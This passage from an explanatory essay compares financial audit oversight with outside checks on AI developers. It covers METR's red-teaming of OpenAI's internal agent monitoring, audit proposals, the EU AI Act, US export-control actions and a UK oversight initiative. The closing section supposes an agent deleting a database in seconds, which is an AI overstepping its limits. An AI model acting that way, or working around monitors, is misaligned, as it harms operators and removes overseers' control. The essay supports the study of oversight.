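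The levels above can also weaken the ones below. The PCAOB's independence, for example, depends heavily on who controls the SEC. In 2010 the Supreme Court made it easier for the SEC to remove PCAOB members. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate's procedural rules kept the provision out of the final law. That July the board's chair left at the request of the SEC's new chairman. The SEC has since appointed a new board chair and approved a 2026 budget about 9% below the previous year's.

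The chain has no single top. Congress can change the laws that courts apply, courts can strike down those laws, and voters elect Congress. Financial auditing is also circular. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, audits the SEC's accounts, and a private accounting firm audits the GAO.

A loop like this is less fragile than a ring of monitors under one administrator's account, because its members have different powers, funding sources and reasons to expose one another, and they leave records that others can check years later. But it is slow. In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred the audit firm BF Borgers for failures that began in 2021 and affected more than 1,500 filings.

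### Outside checks on AI developers

AI developers have no comparable chain above them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps. OpenAI has since widened its coverage, and says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

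This is good evidence that an outside test can improve monitoring. But METR could test the system only because OpenAI gave it access, and it could not make OpenAI fix anything. No official body inspects METR's work the way the PCAOB inspects audit firms. Other researchers can criticise what METR publishes, but they cannot easily repeat a test that depended on private access.

Several proposals would make such checks more regular. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) compares audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI developers to account, and that much depends on who chooses the auditors and what access they get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely partly on what the developer tells them, while the highest is meant to withstand a developer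 that is trying to deceive them. An early version of California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

An AI auditor would have a harder job than an accountant in some ways. Accountants have agreed rules for what a company's books should contain, but there is no agreed standard for monitoring an AI agent adequately. A company's monitoring can also change the day after the audit ends. An auditor who visits once a year could still establish who can switch the monitor off, whether alerts reach a person, and whether the developer keeps records that it cannot alter. Between visits, the auditor would need continuing access to those records.

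Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents more visible and settle who is liable for the harm they cause. Liability would bring in the courts, which can demand documents that a developer would not show a voluntary tester. But courts usually act after the harm is done, so they are a poor safeguard when it is irreversible.

### What governments can check and stop

The European Union has gone furthest in writing human oversight into law. Its AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and intervene or stop them. As Ghanem notes, the Act also requires that these overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before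 anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, since the categories concern uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The Act also requires developers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but research suggests that awareness does little to prevent it.

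The US government has acted more forcefully and with less explanation. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing, although the order says it creates no licensing requirement.

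The government can evidently stop a model, but outsiders have little way of judging whether its reasons are good. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), officials would not disclose how the framework works. Congress can demand the details and a court can review an order, but a developer may comply quietly rather than sue the agency that decides on its next release.

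On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law. The Compact is so far only a proposal, and someone would need to verify any promise to keep humans in control.

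| Overseer | Who can check it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer on duty | Managers, using the log and planted cases | The company's agent, within seconds |
| An AI developer's management | Its board, its investors and any outside tester it admits | Any model or agent that the developer runs |
| An outside tester such as METR | Other researchers, as far as its findings are public | Nothing directly |
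| EU and national regulators | Courts and elected parliaments | Systems that break the AI Act, once the relevant duties apply |
| The US Commerce Department | Congress and the federal courts | Models that it can reach through export controls |
| The UK government | Parliament and the courts | No dedicated power over AI models yet |

The outside bodies that oversee a company have the broadest powers but act the slowest. A regulator may need weeks to learn about a problem and order a stop, while an agent can delete a database in seconds. In an emergency, the company therefore has to rely on its own gate and the engineer on duty. Outside bodies matter more beforehand, when they can check that the gate works and that the engineer has the authority to use it, and afterwards, when managers under commercial pressure want to restart the agent.
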